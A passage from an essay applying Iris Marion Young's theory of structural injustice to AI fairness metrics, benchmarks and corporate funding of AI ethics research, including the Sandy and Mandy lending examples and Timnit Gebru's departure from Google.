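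Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young still calls Sandy's situation an injustice, because it has social causes. She argues that Sandy, who has a steady job and looks after her children well, is not at fault. She also argues that the situation is not bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because anyone could predict that a prosperous city with little non-profit housing would have too few cheap homes. She admits that some people would dispute that it is an injustice, and assumes that it is for the rest of the lecture. A reader who thinks that nobody owes Sandy a home will need a further argument.

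Young uses "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that determine people's options. It includes motorways that planners built decades ago, as well as habits that reinforce themselves. Families who think the suburbs are safer move there, shops and good schools follow them, and the city neighbourhoods they leave become poorer, which makes the suburbs more attractive still. Sandy shares this preference, and by acting on it she adds slightly to the demand that prices her out. Professionals who want to live in the centre also contribute, but nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to a particular buyer.

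An inspector who checked the rents, bus routes and deposit rules separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) conclude from Sandy's case that someone has to examine how the parts work together. Audits of a single algorithm are not designed to do this.

### Five forms of oppression

The main philosophical view Young criticised was the distributive view of justice, which holds that justice is about who gets which benefits and burdens. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter first published in 1990, Young (2014) accepts that distribution matters but argues that justice also concerns who makes decisions, how society divides work, and whose culture counts as normal.

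Suppose two warehouses pay the same wages. In one, the workers help set the pace of work. In the other, software sets it and managers dismiss anyone who falls behind. Comparing pay would miss this difference in control. A defender of the distributive view could treat control as one more benefit to share out, but Young thought this misleading, because power exists in the relations between people. We learn little about the rules that keep the imbalance going by counting how much power each person has.

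Young divides oppression into five "faces", since she thinks no single definition fits every oppressed group:

- Exploitation means that one group works under the control of another and for its benefit.
- Marginalisation means that the labour system has no use for some people, who then lose the chance to take a useful part in society.
- Powerlessness means that people take part but have little say over the terms, and others give their judgement little weight.
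- Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's experience passes for the normal one, so that everyone else seems deviant or inferior.
- Violence means that members of a group live with the risk of attack because of who they are.

None of these requires a tyrant. Young thought most people who help maintain oppression are simply doing their jobs, though she didn't deny that some people harm others on purpose or that privileged groups benefit from oppression.

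Examining the faces of oppression can reveal problems that a pay survey would miss. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) describes data labelling as exploitation because the workers suffer the distress of sorting violent material while other people benefit from the cleaner systems that result. A higher wage would help the labellers in Kenya, but it would not by itself let them refuse a task or question their instructions.

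### Shared responsibility and the powerful

Courts usually assign responsibility by finding out who caused a harm, and blaming that person tends to clear everyone else. Young calls this the liability model and wants to keep it for landlords who neglect their buildings and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. But she thinks it is a poor fit for a housing shortage, because thousands of people contribute to the shortage by doing what law and custom allow.

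For such cases Young proposes political responsibility. Everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they are to blame for the past. They have to act with others and have considerable freedom in deciding how. Sandy has this responsibility too, and Young thinks people in Sandy's position should often lead, since they have the most at stake and know the problem firsthand. How much Young expects of each person depends on their connection to the injustice, their power to change it, their privilege and their interest in change. Her later work adds collective ability, the capacity of existing groups such as trade unions to act together.

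The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), worried that treating responsibility as always about the future lets people off too easily. A city planner who does nothing this year would have the same task next year and never become guilty of neglecting it. A large company could agree that everyone is responsible for high rents and carry on as before.

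According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the political theorist Maeve McKeown divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure when it results from many people acting acceptably, with no intention to exploit anyone. It is avoidable when powerful agents could change the situation but fail to. It is deliberate when powerful agents maintain it for their own gain. McKeown classes homelessness as avoidable because rich states have the means to end it, and sweatshops as deliberate because multinational companies lobby to keep wages low by threatening to move their money elsewhere. In avoidable and deliberate cases, McKeown holds the powerful morally responsible for changing the situation.

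This deals with Nussbaum's worry fairly well, but it depends on showing that someone could have acted. Homeowners may vote out a mayor who wants more homes built, for example. Young also played down blame on practical grounds, because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and accuse someone else, which makes it harder to work together. That is plausible for a city's renters and homeowners, but less persuasive for a company that profits from the injustice and may not respond to anything gentler than blame.

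### Mandy's fair loan

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) adapts Sandy's story to include a lending algorithm. The new protagonist, Mandy, is a low-paid single mother of two in a fast-growing city. A large technology company has moved in, and its well-paid employees are buying up property and driving up rents. Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more, and she can no longer afford to rent anywhere. She applies for a loan from a bank that now uses the technology company's software to allocate loans.

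Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans for residents. Its ethicists make the algorithm satisfy a fairness metric called equality of opportunity, which requires equally qualified applicants from each group to have the same chance of approval. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has "operationalized social justice".

Kasirzadeh expects the loan to leave Mandy worse off in the long run, though she gives no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that Mandy can afford $1,000 a month and the cheapest suitable flat costs $1,600. A loan of $14,400 would cover the difference for two years. After that, she would still be $600 a month short and would also owe $14,400 plus interest.

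The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Most fairness metrics specify how a system should share something out, such as loans, risk scores or errors.
2. Some injustices come from rules, markets and relations of power that continue however one system shares things out.
3. An algorithm operates within those relations, so its effect on people depends on them.
4. A system can therefore satisfy a fairness metric without reducing the injustice that people face.
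5. Anyone judging whether a system is fair must therefore also examine those relations, and what the people who shape them ought to do.

The fourth step seems right. Imagine 1,000 households, half from each of two groups, competing for 900 affordable homes. If prejudiced lenders turned away applicants from one group, all 100 households left without a home might come from that group. A fair lender could split the shortfall evenly, with 50 from each group, but 100 households would still be without a home. Naudts adds that a metric covers only the people who were in a position to apply.

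A fair lender still helps the group that lenders used to turn away, so Kasirzadeh goes too far in calling a fair algorithm's social significance negligible when the algorithm ignores the cause of the injustice. A loan might also have helped Sandy more than Mandy, because Sandy needed three months' rent only once and could apparently have managed the monthly payments afterwards. But there were too few homes, so if Sandy had got one, another family might have missed out.

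The fifth step is more open to dispute. Someone could accept the first four and still use "fair" only for the narrow comparison between groups, saying that Mandy got a fair loan in an unjust city. This is partly a disagreement about a word, but the word matters when a company uses it to suggest that it has dealt with the whole problem.

Mandy's story also fits Young's theory less neatly than Sandy's does. Kasirzadeh says a structural injustice can occur without anyone being to blame, but she also calls the company's effect on living conditions the key cause of this one. In McKeown's terms, the injustice looks avoidable, or deliberate if the company has lobbied to keep rents high. The city council may be as responsible as the company, since rents rise faster when a city allows few new homes.

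Kasirzadeh proposes "responsible algorithmic fairness", which keeps the metrics but makes them part of a wider inquiry. Under this proposal, the few people who choose a metric should ask whether it contributes to structural injustice, and companies with great influence should do more than others to reduce that injustice. Researchers should study a metric's formal properties together with the power relations around the system. Computer scientists have duties as citizens as well as engineers, and should look for ways algorithms could repair bad structures.

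The most useful part of the proposal may be that developers should weigh a technical fix against other remedies. Mandy's technology company would have to compare its loans with, for example, paying for new homes. Kasirzadeh does not explain how to make this comparison, and says that future work must make the idea of structural injustice more precise.

### Ideal theory and fairness metrics

A related criticism is aimed at ideal theory, which works out what a perfectly just society would be like. Its best-known practitioner is the American philosopher John Rawls. Non-ideal theory starts from existing injustices and asks what causes them and what people should do about them. In 2005 the philosopher Charles Mills criticised ideal theory for its reliance on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". Mills thought this suited privileged people, whose lives come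 closest to the ideal.

Fazelpour and Lipton made a similar case against fairness metrics in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). A designer who relies on a metric imagines a just world in which, for example, two groups get loans at the same rate, then measures how far the real system falls short and adjusts the system to close the gap. But the size of the gap does not show what caused it, and closing it may not make the world any more just.

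Suppose two banks each approve 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 40 per cent from another, so a metric that compares approval rates gives both banks the same result. At the first bank, the staff are prejudiced. At the second, the staff are impartial, but past discrimination has left the second group with smaller savings. Approving 50 per cent of each group would roughly correct the first bank's mistake, but at the second bank it might give people loans they cannot repay.

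*Ideal theory in AI ethics* (Estrada, 2020) reports that Fazelpour and Lipton want researchers to build causal models from evidence about how injustice works, and to use human judgement to understand the setting. This is good advice, although people who disagree about justice often disagree about causes too. Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism is weaker against Narayanan's view that a gap is a reason to look for its cause. Non-ideal theorists also still need some idea of what justice requires to tell whether a change is an improvement.

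Estrada extends the charge to AI ethics as a whole, saying that researchers compare "a thousand models of fairness" while neglecting actual injustice. Estrada's evidence is mostly an impression of the field. The charge may have been justified in 2020, but the conference papers that Birhane and colleagues counted were already becoming less abstract.

### A Rawlsian reply

Although Young criticised theories of justice that focus on distribution, she agreed with Rawls that justice is mainly about structure, but thought he said too little about what structure is. Many designers of fairness metrics cite Rawls, whose theory of distribution holds that a just society guarantees equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. He meant these principles for what he called the basic structure of society, which includes the legal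 system, markets, property and the family. A follower of Rawls who visited Mandy's city would therefore ask about wages, rents and property law, and would not be satisfied with a fair loan algorithm.

AI researchers have sometimes misread Rawls. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that going from his principles for basic institutions to a rule for an algorithm's outputs is too big a jump. Some researchers also apply his principle about the worst off to racial groups, although Rawls meant people with the least income and wealth. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that AI should count as part of the basic structure, which would make the jump smaller.

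The Rawlsian reply considerably narrows Kasirzadeh's conclusion, because her example is an objection to distributing one good through one system, not to distributive theories in general. Distributing enough cheap homes, or enough income to pay the rent, would solve Mandy's housing problem. She might still have no say in how the company changes her city, a problem that Young's concern with decision-making addresses. But Rawls's theory partly addresses it too, because his basic liberties include political ones.

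On Silva's reading, Rawls would permit society to leave a prejudice alone if removing it delayed progress towards the ideal, and Silva thinks this is another reason that Rawls fails. Silva illustrates such a prejudice with the teacher Jane Elliott, who divided her class by eye colour after Martin Luther King's murder in 1968 and told the children that those with blue eyes were superior. Silva imagines that the teacher gets so used to looking away from the brown-eyed children that she never notices when a clever girl called Suzy raises her hand.

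This seems too harsh, because Rawls's own principles demand fair opportunity, and a pupil whom the teacher ignores for her eye colour lacks it. But Silva is right that the principles give little help in noticing Suzy's hand. Silva argues that Young's theory does better because it makes room for groups in which people compare their experiences and name what has happened to them.

### Whether "structure" is too vague

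Himmelreich and Lim defend Young's approach in *AI and Structural Injustice* but admit that understanding a structural problem may be as hard as solving it. They say sceptics see the theory as a set of conjectures without clear causal mechanisms. Their best answer to the sceptics is an example from American health care.

Hospitals used an algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra care. It predicted medical costs equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a test that compared predicted with actual costs. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Researchers found in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 per cent to more than 46 per cent.

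Himmelreich and Lim offer several explanations for the lower spending, including doctors' assumptions about Black patients, the distance to hospitals and clinics, and Black Americans' distrust of the medical system. These are all specific enough to test. If distance matters, for example, the gap in spending should be smaller among patients who live equally close to a hospital. "Structure" therefore covers several ordinary hypotheses, and it is vague only when someone offers it as an explanation by itself.

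The example also shows that structural analysis can lead to a technical fix. A developer who understands why spending differs can train the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost. This would bring more Black patients into the programme, but they would still live just as far from a hospital.

Some structural problems arise before there is a system to fix. Lin and Chen note that in the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. If developers choose projects by available funding, they will build more tools for cystic fibrosis. An auditor could find each tool accurate and fair without noticing that nobody had built one for sickle cell anaemia.

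Deciding what to do with such findings is harder. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) proposes asking whether using an algorithm worsens or reduces existing racial inequality. In an example it borrows from the writer Cathy O'Neil, a car insurer tracks where and when people drive. Someone with a badly paid job and irregular shifts may have to drive through dangerous areas and so pay a higher premium. Poorer drivers in the United States are disproportionately Black, so even an accurate premium can worsen racial inequality.

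Kassam and Marino's question gives a clear direction but not a complete answer. If the insurer charges these drivers less than it expects them to cost, other customers or shareholders must cover the difference, and some of those customers may also be poor. A public subsidy might be fairer, but the insurer cannot introduce one.

### What a formal model can capture

A paper from the 2024 AIES conference suggests that mathematics can deal with some structural inequality. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, begin by assuming that no real system will achieve a perfectly just distribution. They then test whether its failures fall more heavily on some groups than on others. If the ideal is equality, any two equally deserving people i and j should receive the same benefit u:

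u(i) = u(j)

Real systems will never satisfy this exactly, so a second test compares the average benefit U in groups a and b:

E(U, given group a) = E(U, given group b)

where E again means the average. Suppose that a teacher gives a C to every member of a small group who deserves a B, and marks everyone else correctly. The spread of marks across the whole class may look acceptable, but the second test will reveal the bias.

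Another of their examples has six people earning 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of groups A and B alternate up the wage scale, so group A averages 30 euros and group B averages 40. In the other, the three members of group B, which is marginalised, earn the three lowest wages, so group B averages 20 euros and group A averages 50. The lowest wage is 10 euros in both versions, so they are equivalent under a theory based only on the position of the worst-off person. Comparing the groups shows the difference.

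Hertweck and colleagues call such patterns structural injustice and agree with Kasirzadeh's criticism of fairness metrics, but they say in a footnote that they do not mean quite what Young meant. The difference is large. In one of their examples, only 1 per cent of people in each of two groups have enough to live on. By their definition this population has no structural injustice, though it fails their separate test of whether people have enough. Young would ask what keeps the other 99 per cent poor and who gains from it.

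A model closer to Young's idea would represent the process that produces the outcome. For example, it might simulate how landlords respond to richer tenants and how the number of evictions changes under a different planning rule. This could show a good deal about deprivation but less about domination, because a tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time is in a weak position even if her rent is low and he never evicts her.

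### AI benchmarks as a test case

Branford and Kraft apply Young's theory to the benchmarks used to compare AI models. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. Public leaderboards rank models by their scores, and a high rank brings a developer customers, citations and trust. Branford and Kraft argue that this arrangement involves four of Young's five faces of oppression.

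| Face | Claim | Main support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to improve scores, but rich companies gain most from the results | Mostly argument, with earlier studies of benchmarking culture |
| Marginalisation | Labs with little computing power and researchers who study less common languages get little recognition | Most popular benchmarks test only English, and several of 20 question sets over-represented men or Western places |
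| Powerlessness | Users have to trust scores they cannot check, and researchers pursue goals that others have set | Mostly argument, with the role of testing in the EU's AI Act |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's standard passes for a neutral one | Researchers' wide reliance on a single tool for scoring toxic language |

There is good evidence that benchmarks have serious flaws. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had either no definition of what they measured or a contested one, and slightly under half came with no evidence or reasoning to show that they measured what they were meant to measure.

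The paper also describes two scandals. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems produced by Epoch AI, and the two companies agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the benchmark results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". These are the most striking cases in the paper, but they are poor examples of structural injustice because identifiable companies misled the public. Young's liability model fits them better.

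There is much less evidence that benchmarks oppress researchers. Branford and Kraft report no data on whether researchers who ignore leaderboards publish less, lose funding or leave the field, or whether this happens more to some groups than others. They also acknowledge that Young's idea of powerlessness contrasts professionals with people who take orders, and that AI researchers would normally count as professionals. A researcher who has to chase a pointless score has a reasonable complaint, but the labellers in Kenya are in a much worse position.

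Branford and Kraft do not compare benchmarking with a realistic alternative either. A public test lets an unknown lab show that its model is as good as a famous company's. Without one, buyers might rely even more on reputation. Branford and Kraft also suspect that scores support a myth about machines that reason. Their suspicion is less convincing now that AI systems produce proofs and working programs, which people can check without a benchmark.

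Branford and Kraft classify the injustice as avoidable because the leading companies have the power to change the system and continue to benefit from it. This is clearly true of secrecy, since a company would lose almost nothing by disclosing what it has funded. It is less clearly true of the race itself, because a company that stopped reporting scores might lose customers to its rivals without ending the race. The companies might have to act together or wait for a regulator.

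The paper is most persuasive on the limits of making a test fairer. A benchmark's creators could include equal numbers of questions about men and women and cover every region of the world. This would remove much of the bias in the questions, but the same few institutions would still decide which abilities were worth testing. Branford and Kraft therefore want many local tests, designed with the people the systems affect, and public bodies where those people can challenge the results. Their proposal would spread control more widely but make it harder for buyers and regulators to compare models.

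## Why institutions favour the narrower questions

The leading AI companies employ many AI ethicists and help fund the research of many more. Critics often infer that AI ethics is narrow because this protects the companies. On this self-interest explanation, a company promotes bias testing because it makes the company look responsible without changing its business. Another explanation is convenience, which involves no corporate strategy. Computer scientists may study fairness metrics because they are trained in mathematics, and lawyers may write about discrimination because there is already law on it. If so, AI ethics might have turned out much the same without corporate money.

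The explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Independent funding would widen the field if companies are steering it, but would change much less if researchers would choose narrow questions anyway.

### Ethics as a substitute for law

Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines and industry associations both serve to head off legislation. A company can point to its membership in an association whenever someone proposes regulation. Google called for laws on AI in 2019, but Hagendorff found its proposals vague.

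Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation" and gives the example of Google DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. At a conference, a member of its ethics team insisted that the company was behaving ethically and blamed the British government for the breach. Wagner also criticises the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission did not apply it to digital technology instead of restating rights as ethical guidance, which makes them look optional.

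The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the Commission's guidelines, accused companies of paying for ethics research to stall regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). The EU passed a binding AI law in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent one, though they may have delayed or softened it.

Rodrigo Ochigame made a version of this argument as an insider in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), after 14 months as a graduate student in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame describes three ways to govern a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, pass moderate laws that require technical adjustments without much effect on profits, or restrict or ban its use. Companies tend to support voluntary principles and moderate laws and to oppose restrictions. In 2019, when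 San Francisco and three other cities banned face recognition, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a law that would require measures such as bias tests. Large firms may even prefer such a law to none, because they can more easily afford to comply.

This claim is subtler than Hagendorff's because it allows that companies may welcome some regulation. It also explains why they would favour technically tractable issues, since engineers can change a system to satisfy a law about bias but not to get around a ban.

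Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI, an association that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the scores outright, but the draft focused on how to use them responsibly. Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, complained in a private message that the Partnership would "water down" such objections. The final statement did add that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone.

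This is odd evidence for self-interest because, as Ochigame notes, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold bail software. They may have feared a precedent, or people who build software may have treated the bill as a software problem. Face recognition is better evidence of self-interest, since all five founding companies were in that market. Ochigame also reports that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, privately described the promotion of AI ethics as "whitewashing" but said they had begun with better intentions. If so, the Partnership came to serve companies over time and did not start as a deception.

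Tafani (2022), in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, goes further and argues that technology giants deliberately spread AI ethics to replace costly questions of structural injustice with engineering problems, much as tobacco companies paid for science that suited them. Part of the argument is that machine learning predicts people's actions no better than astrology does. This is wrong as a general claim, since the model that predicted reoffending in Broward County did much better than chance. The charge of deliberate deception also requires evidence of what the companies intended, and there is little.

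### Seven statements of values

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) looked for the assumptions behind seven public statements on ethical AI from December 2015 to May 2018. The issuers included OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police. But they also included academics in Montréal, a community of fair machine learning researchers, and human rights organisations.

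The statements treated AI as inevitable and made experts, mostly technical and sometimes legal, responsible for ensuring it was well designed. They never gave business decisions the same scrutiny as design decisions. None offered "not building" as a real alternative. The human rights organisations came closest, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high. Greene and colleagues suggest that the involvement of AI companies may explain this reluctance to limit the technology.

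The self-interest explanation fits the Partnership better than it fits the human rights organisations, which had no AI products to sell but still took for granted that companies would collect the data. The study therefore supports the convenience explanation at least as much. But it is a close reading of only seven documents, and other readers might have found different themes.

Axon's later history suggests that weak ethics bodies can sometimes influence what a company builds. Greene and colleagues point out that Axon's ethics board had no veto. In 2019, however, Axon followed the board's advice and decided not to put face recognition on its body cameras. Three years later, Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, although the board had advised against even a limited trial. Axon paused the project after an outcry, and most of the board resigned.

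### Who pays for the research

Tafani says that AI ethics is promoted and funded "almost entirely" by big technology companies. The best-known study of this funding, Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), supports a weaker claim. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, and could establish the funding of 33. Of these, 19 (58 per cent) had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. All but one of the 33 had some tie to these companies when student funding and past jobs, including internships, were also counted.

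These figures are weaker evidence about AI ethics than they seem. The share with direct funding was also 58 per cent among professors working on any kind of AI (48 of 83), and 52 per cent among all the computer scientists (77 of 149). Companies seem to have funded AI researchers generally rather than singling out those who wrote about ethics. The sample also omits philosophers, sociologists and lawyers, who write much of the structural criticism.

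Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence research even when companies do not intend it to, because academics who need grants will adapt their questions to what funders like. They did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, and they say they cannot prove that companies meant to influence anyone. In the tobacco industry, lawsuits eventually showed that companies did mean to influence research. Cigarette companies had set up a research council that paid for a good deal of sound science, but its lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and steered money towards the basic biology of cancer. A critic of AI ethics might say that work on fairness metrics plays a similar role, because it is real science on a question that does not threaten the funder.

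Companies also have a presence at the conferences. Google sponsored the AI ethics conference FAccT in each of its first three years. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019, and all but one had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

Some researchers at FAccT have objected to industry's influence on research. In a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant wrote that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research", and another wanted stricter disclosure of funding. Others hoped the conference would find a way for industry to contribute, because companies employ many good researchers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites a study by Young and colleagues which found that corporate influence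 had led to conflicts of interest in FAccT's peer review. The paper also cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can study more novel topics.

The most direct comparison of company and university research gives the self-interest explanation little support. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three machine learning conferences. Company papers used terms related to social impact no less often than academic papers did. A search for terms cannot show whether a paper contains any criticism, so company papers may still be narrower. They also found that 15 to 20 per cent of purely academic papers acknowledged some industry support, while only three papers in the whole collection contained a conflict-of-interest statement.

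Later work suggests that industry ties remain important. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite each other and neglect unfunded work. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the prominent papers had discernible industry ties, although only one in five disclosed any. It is unclear from the study whether ties made scientists prominent or prominent scientists attracted ties.

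Corporate money has also supported the structural critique. The AI Now Institute received some of its funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, and its co-founder Kate Crawford was a Microsoft researcher. Luke Stark worked at Microsoft when he and his co-authors criticised the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft had helped to found. Companies may tolerate a few critics to look open-minded. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a conference on competition law for which Google planned to invite a "token Google critic". But AI Now would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted to fund only harmless research.

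### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led its Ethical AI team. Gebru had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It discussed the energy needed to train them, the racist and sexist material in their training data, and their ability to produce fluent but misleading text. Google managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

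Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and on what grounds. She said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also objected to an email in which she had criticised its diversity efforts to colleagues. Gebru says that she did not resign and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He said reviewers had found that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Several of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule, and that reviewers normally checked for confidential information rather than judging how a paper covered earlier work. Thousands of Google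 employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

Many critics took Gebru's side. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) calls the departure a firing and warns that corporate funding can skew research even without open censorship. The case does not depend entirely on who was right about the resignation, because on both accounts Google managers decided whether staff could put their names to a paper criticising a technology central to the company's business. The managers had a conflict of interest even if every fault they found in the paper was real. Abdalla and Abdalla note that leaked documents also showed Google telling scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

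The dispute at Google over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is good evidence that commercial interests affect ethics research inside a company, but weaker evidence about universities. Google did not suppress the paper, which appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and became far better known because of the dispute. One of its subjects was bias, which critics usually regard as a safe topic for companies. Bias seems to be a less safe topic when the remedy might be a smaller model, or no model at all, rather than a better one.

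### Narayanan's six reasons

Narayanan spent years in the fairness research community, co-wrote a textbook on the subject and then moved on, disillusioned. Narayanan thinks civil rights groups, academics and journalists made fairness the dominant concern about automated decisions, each for different reasons.

One reason is that fairness can be studied mathematically. A fairness metric gives computer scientists and statisticians a well-defined problem they can work on without considering the organisation that uses the algorithm. Another reason is that discrimination law is well established. Applying it to algorithms gives legal scholars many new puzzles, whereas it is less clear what they would contribute to redesigning how companies hire. The law also gives businesses a reason to care about fairness, since they want to avoid being sued.

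Fairness also appeals to moral intuition. Most people could see at once why ProPublica's figures for COMPAS looked unfair, though the public hardly noticed the scholarly debate that followed. A missing right of appeal causes less outrage. Algorithms also draw new attention to old problems. Bias is easier to measure in one central system than in the decisions of thousands of managers, and a biased algorithm was more newsworthy than a biased labour market.

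Narayanan's fifth reason is that fairness work lets researchers promote political values indirectly. Proposals to redistribute money or opportunities are highly partisan in the United States, but researchers can seem to avoid the political argument by presenting them as technical corrections or as the enforcement of existing law. Narayanan thinks this only postpones the argument, because someone still has to decide how large a correction to make. In 2017 the fairness researcher Solon Barocas warned that many such efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance when people recognised this.

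The sixth reason is that companies co-opted fairness. They found it much less threatening than calls for systemic reform, so they renamed it "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" and reduced it to vague principles that small technical changes could satisfy.

Of Narayanan's six reasons, only co-optation depends on companies protecting themselves from criticism, although their fear of lawsuits also contributes to the legal reason. Narayanan does not say how much weight each reason deserves, and bases the list on experience rather than a study. The list is still a more believable history than Ochigame's description of AI ethics as "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS appeared in 2016, two years before Facebook and IBM announced their tools for detecting bias.

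The earlier history is less clear-cut. Microsoft researchers wrote the 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, who also helped to invent differential privacy, told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. Microsoft managers encouraged the research because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted it to be "free of regulatory problems". Her concern about discrimination, her mathematical skill and her employer's interest all favoured this research. Existing law helped to create that interest, so the research was partly a response to regulation rather than a way to escape it.

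### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful cases are problems that researchers could easily measure but companies might prefer to leave alone. One is the validity of hiring software, meaning whether its scores predict job performance. An employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their later performance, and psychologists have long experience with such studies. Yet Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity. Vendors have meanwhile gained considerable publicity from bias audits, which they present to clients as reassurance.

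The few outside tests have not been reassuring. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, the hiring tool Retorio scored the same performance much higher. Self-interest explains why vendors publicise bias audits and avoid validity audits, because a bad validity result would give customers a reason to stop buying. Convenience cannot explain it, since validity is about as measurable as bias.

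Narayanan finds companies and governments more willing to fix a statistical disparity than to offer people a meaningful appeal against an automated decision. Appeals require staff, and many organisations buy the software to save on staff. Appeals also interest computer scientists less, so both staffing and researchers' interests may explain the preference.

Other evidence suggests that institutions favour the narrower questions because they are convenient. The human rights organisations in Greene and colleagues' sample accepted many of the same assumptions as the companies, and many academics without corporate grants have worked on fairness metrics. Companies also do not seem to follow a common plan. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and found considerable variation in how firms used ethics.

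Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the same academics' topics before and after their first corporate grant, or by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recommends ethics approval for company studies, perhaps with public registration, which would show how much company research goes unpublished. Internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco industry would be the best evidence of intent.

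Narayanan notes that many scholars assume narrow fixes prevent larger reforms, but that this is hard to test because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done if companies had never published principles.

The best current explanation for why fairness became prominent seems to be a mix of researchers' skills, public outrage and discrimination law. Company interests better explain which parts of the subject companies adopted and which they avoided. Together, these influences could narrow the field without any conspiracy, because researchers already want to do some work that companies are comfortable with, and companies only have to fund and publicise it.

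### When criticism turns into contempt

Accusations of ethics washing can discredit moral philosophy as well as the companies accused. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against "ethics bashing", which reduces moral philosophy to the ethics boards and voluntary codes that companies have set up. Bietti attributes it to three misunderstandings: that ethics is a communications strategy, that philosophy is an alternative to political organising, and that moral reasoning has no bearing on practical problems.

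Bietti replies that moral philosophy is a method of inquiry and does not commit anyone to self-regulation. A philosopher can ask whether a company should have an ethics board at all. The critics also depend on moral reasoning. Tafani makes a moral argument when she objects that automated decisions treat people as things, and so does anyone who claims that an unequal arrangement is unjust.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, a comment for the University of Oxford, Harcourt (2026) adds that criticising AI can become a way to hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Young's idea of shared responsibility partly supports this, but a company that designs and sells a system has far more control over it than its users do.

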